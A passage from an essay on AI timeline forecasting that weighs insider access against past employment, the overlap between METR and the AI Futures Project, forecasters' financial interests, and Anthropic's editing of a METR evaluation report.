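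Current access to a lab's models is more useful for forecasting than past employment at a lab. METR made its observations about Mythos 5.2 on 23 September and published them on 9 November, after Anthropic had reviewed and edited the text and METR had approved the final version. For nearly seven weeks, people with access knew about a substantial improvement that former employees could only guess at. METR's later investigation at Anthropic changed the AI Futures Project's forecast more than anything the project's members had learned at OpenAI.

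Even METR's evidence isn't independent of the forecasters who rely on it. Nikola Jurkovic, who co-wrote the timeline forecast for *AI 2027*, also co-wrote METR's original paper on those horizons and its November 2026 update. This isn't improper, and it means the forecast came from someone who understood the data. But when METR's results and the AI Futures Project's forecasts agree, they shouldn't count as two independent sources.

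Five well-known forecasters are also too few to show that former insiders have special foresight. If Karpathy, LeCun, Sutskever, Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner each had an independent 30% chance of looking right by luck, the chance that at least one of them would look right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

Some of the arguments don't depend on inside knowledge. Narayanan, an academic, told a machine-learning conference in July 2026 that no milestone in a company's lab would suddenly put everyone out of work. He based this on the history of inventions such as electricity. A former OpenAI researcher may know more about what the next model can do, but has no particular advantage in judging how quickly hospitals will change their procedures.

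### Who profits from which forecast

Nearly everyone in the dispute has a financial interest in it. AMI Labs and Safe Superintelligence need investors to believe that today's methods lack something essential. Sutton, Silver and Tworek also run start-ups built on that belief. OpenAI and Anthropic benefit from the opposite belief, since rapid progress justifies their spending and share prices. Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund. Kokotajlo's group sells no models, but its influence depends on people taking short timelines seriously.

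The order of events suggests that most of them held their opinions before they had a financial interest in them. LeCun criticised language models while he worked for Meta, which was building them. Aschenbrenner published his essays before he started his fund, and Karpathy praised coding agents months before he joined Anthropic. Investors still affect what the public hears, because they give money and attention to people with bold and distinctive views. They have little reason to back someone who thinks human-level AI is perhaps 12 years off and will come by roughly the present route.

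None of this helps decide who is right. LeCun's argument from compounding errors fails because models can go back and correct themselves, whether or not he has a company. Karpathy's point that a model learns little about a long attempt from a single final score is sound regardless of who employs him. Motives matter more where an argument can't be checked, as with Sutskever's claim that an unnamed principle is missing or an employee's impression of an unreleased model.

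Commercial interests do the most damage when they lead labs to withhold evidence. Naam criticises Anthropic for making METR remove the most persuasive parts of its report. He contrasts this with OpenAI, which published its models' results on its own staff's tasks even though they were much less flattering than results on the usual tests. The case for superintelligence in 2027 now depends largely on Anthropic's data, and outsiders can't check whether its models have the same trouble with ordinary office work as OpenAI's do. Anthropic may have good commercial or security reasons for this secrecy.
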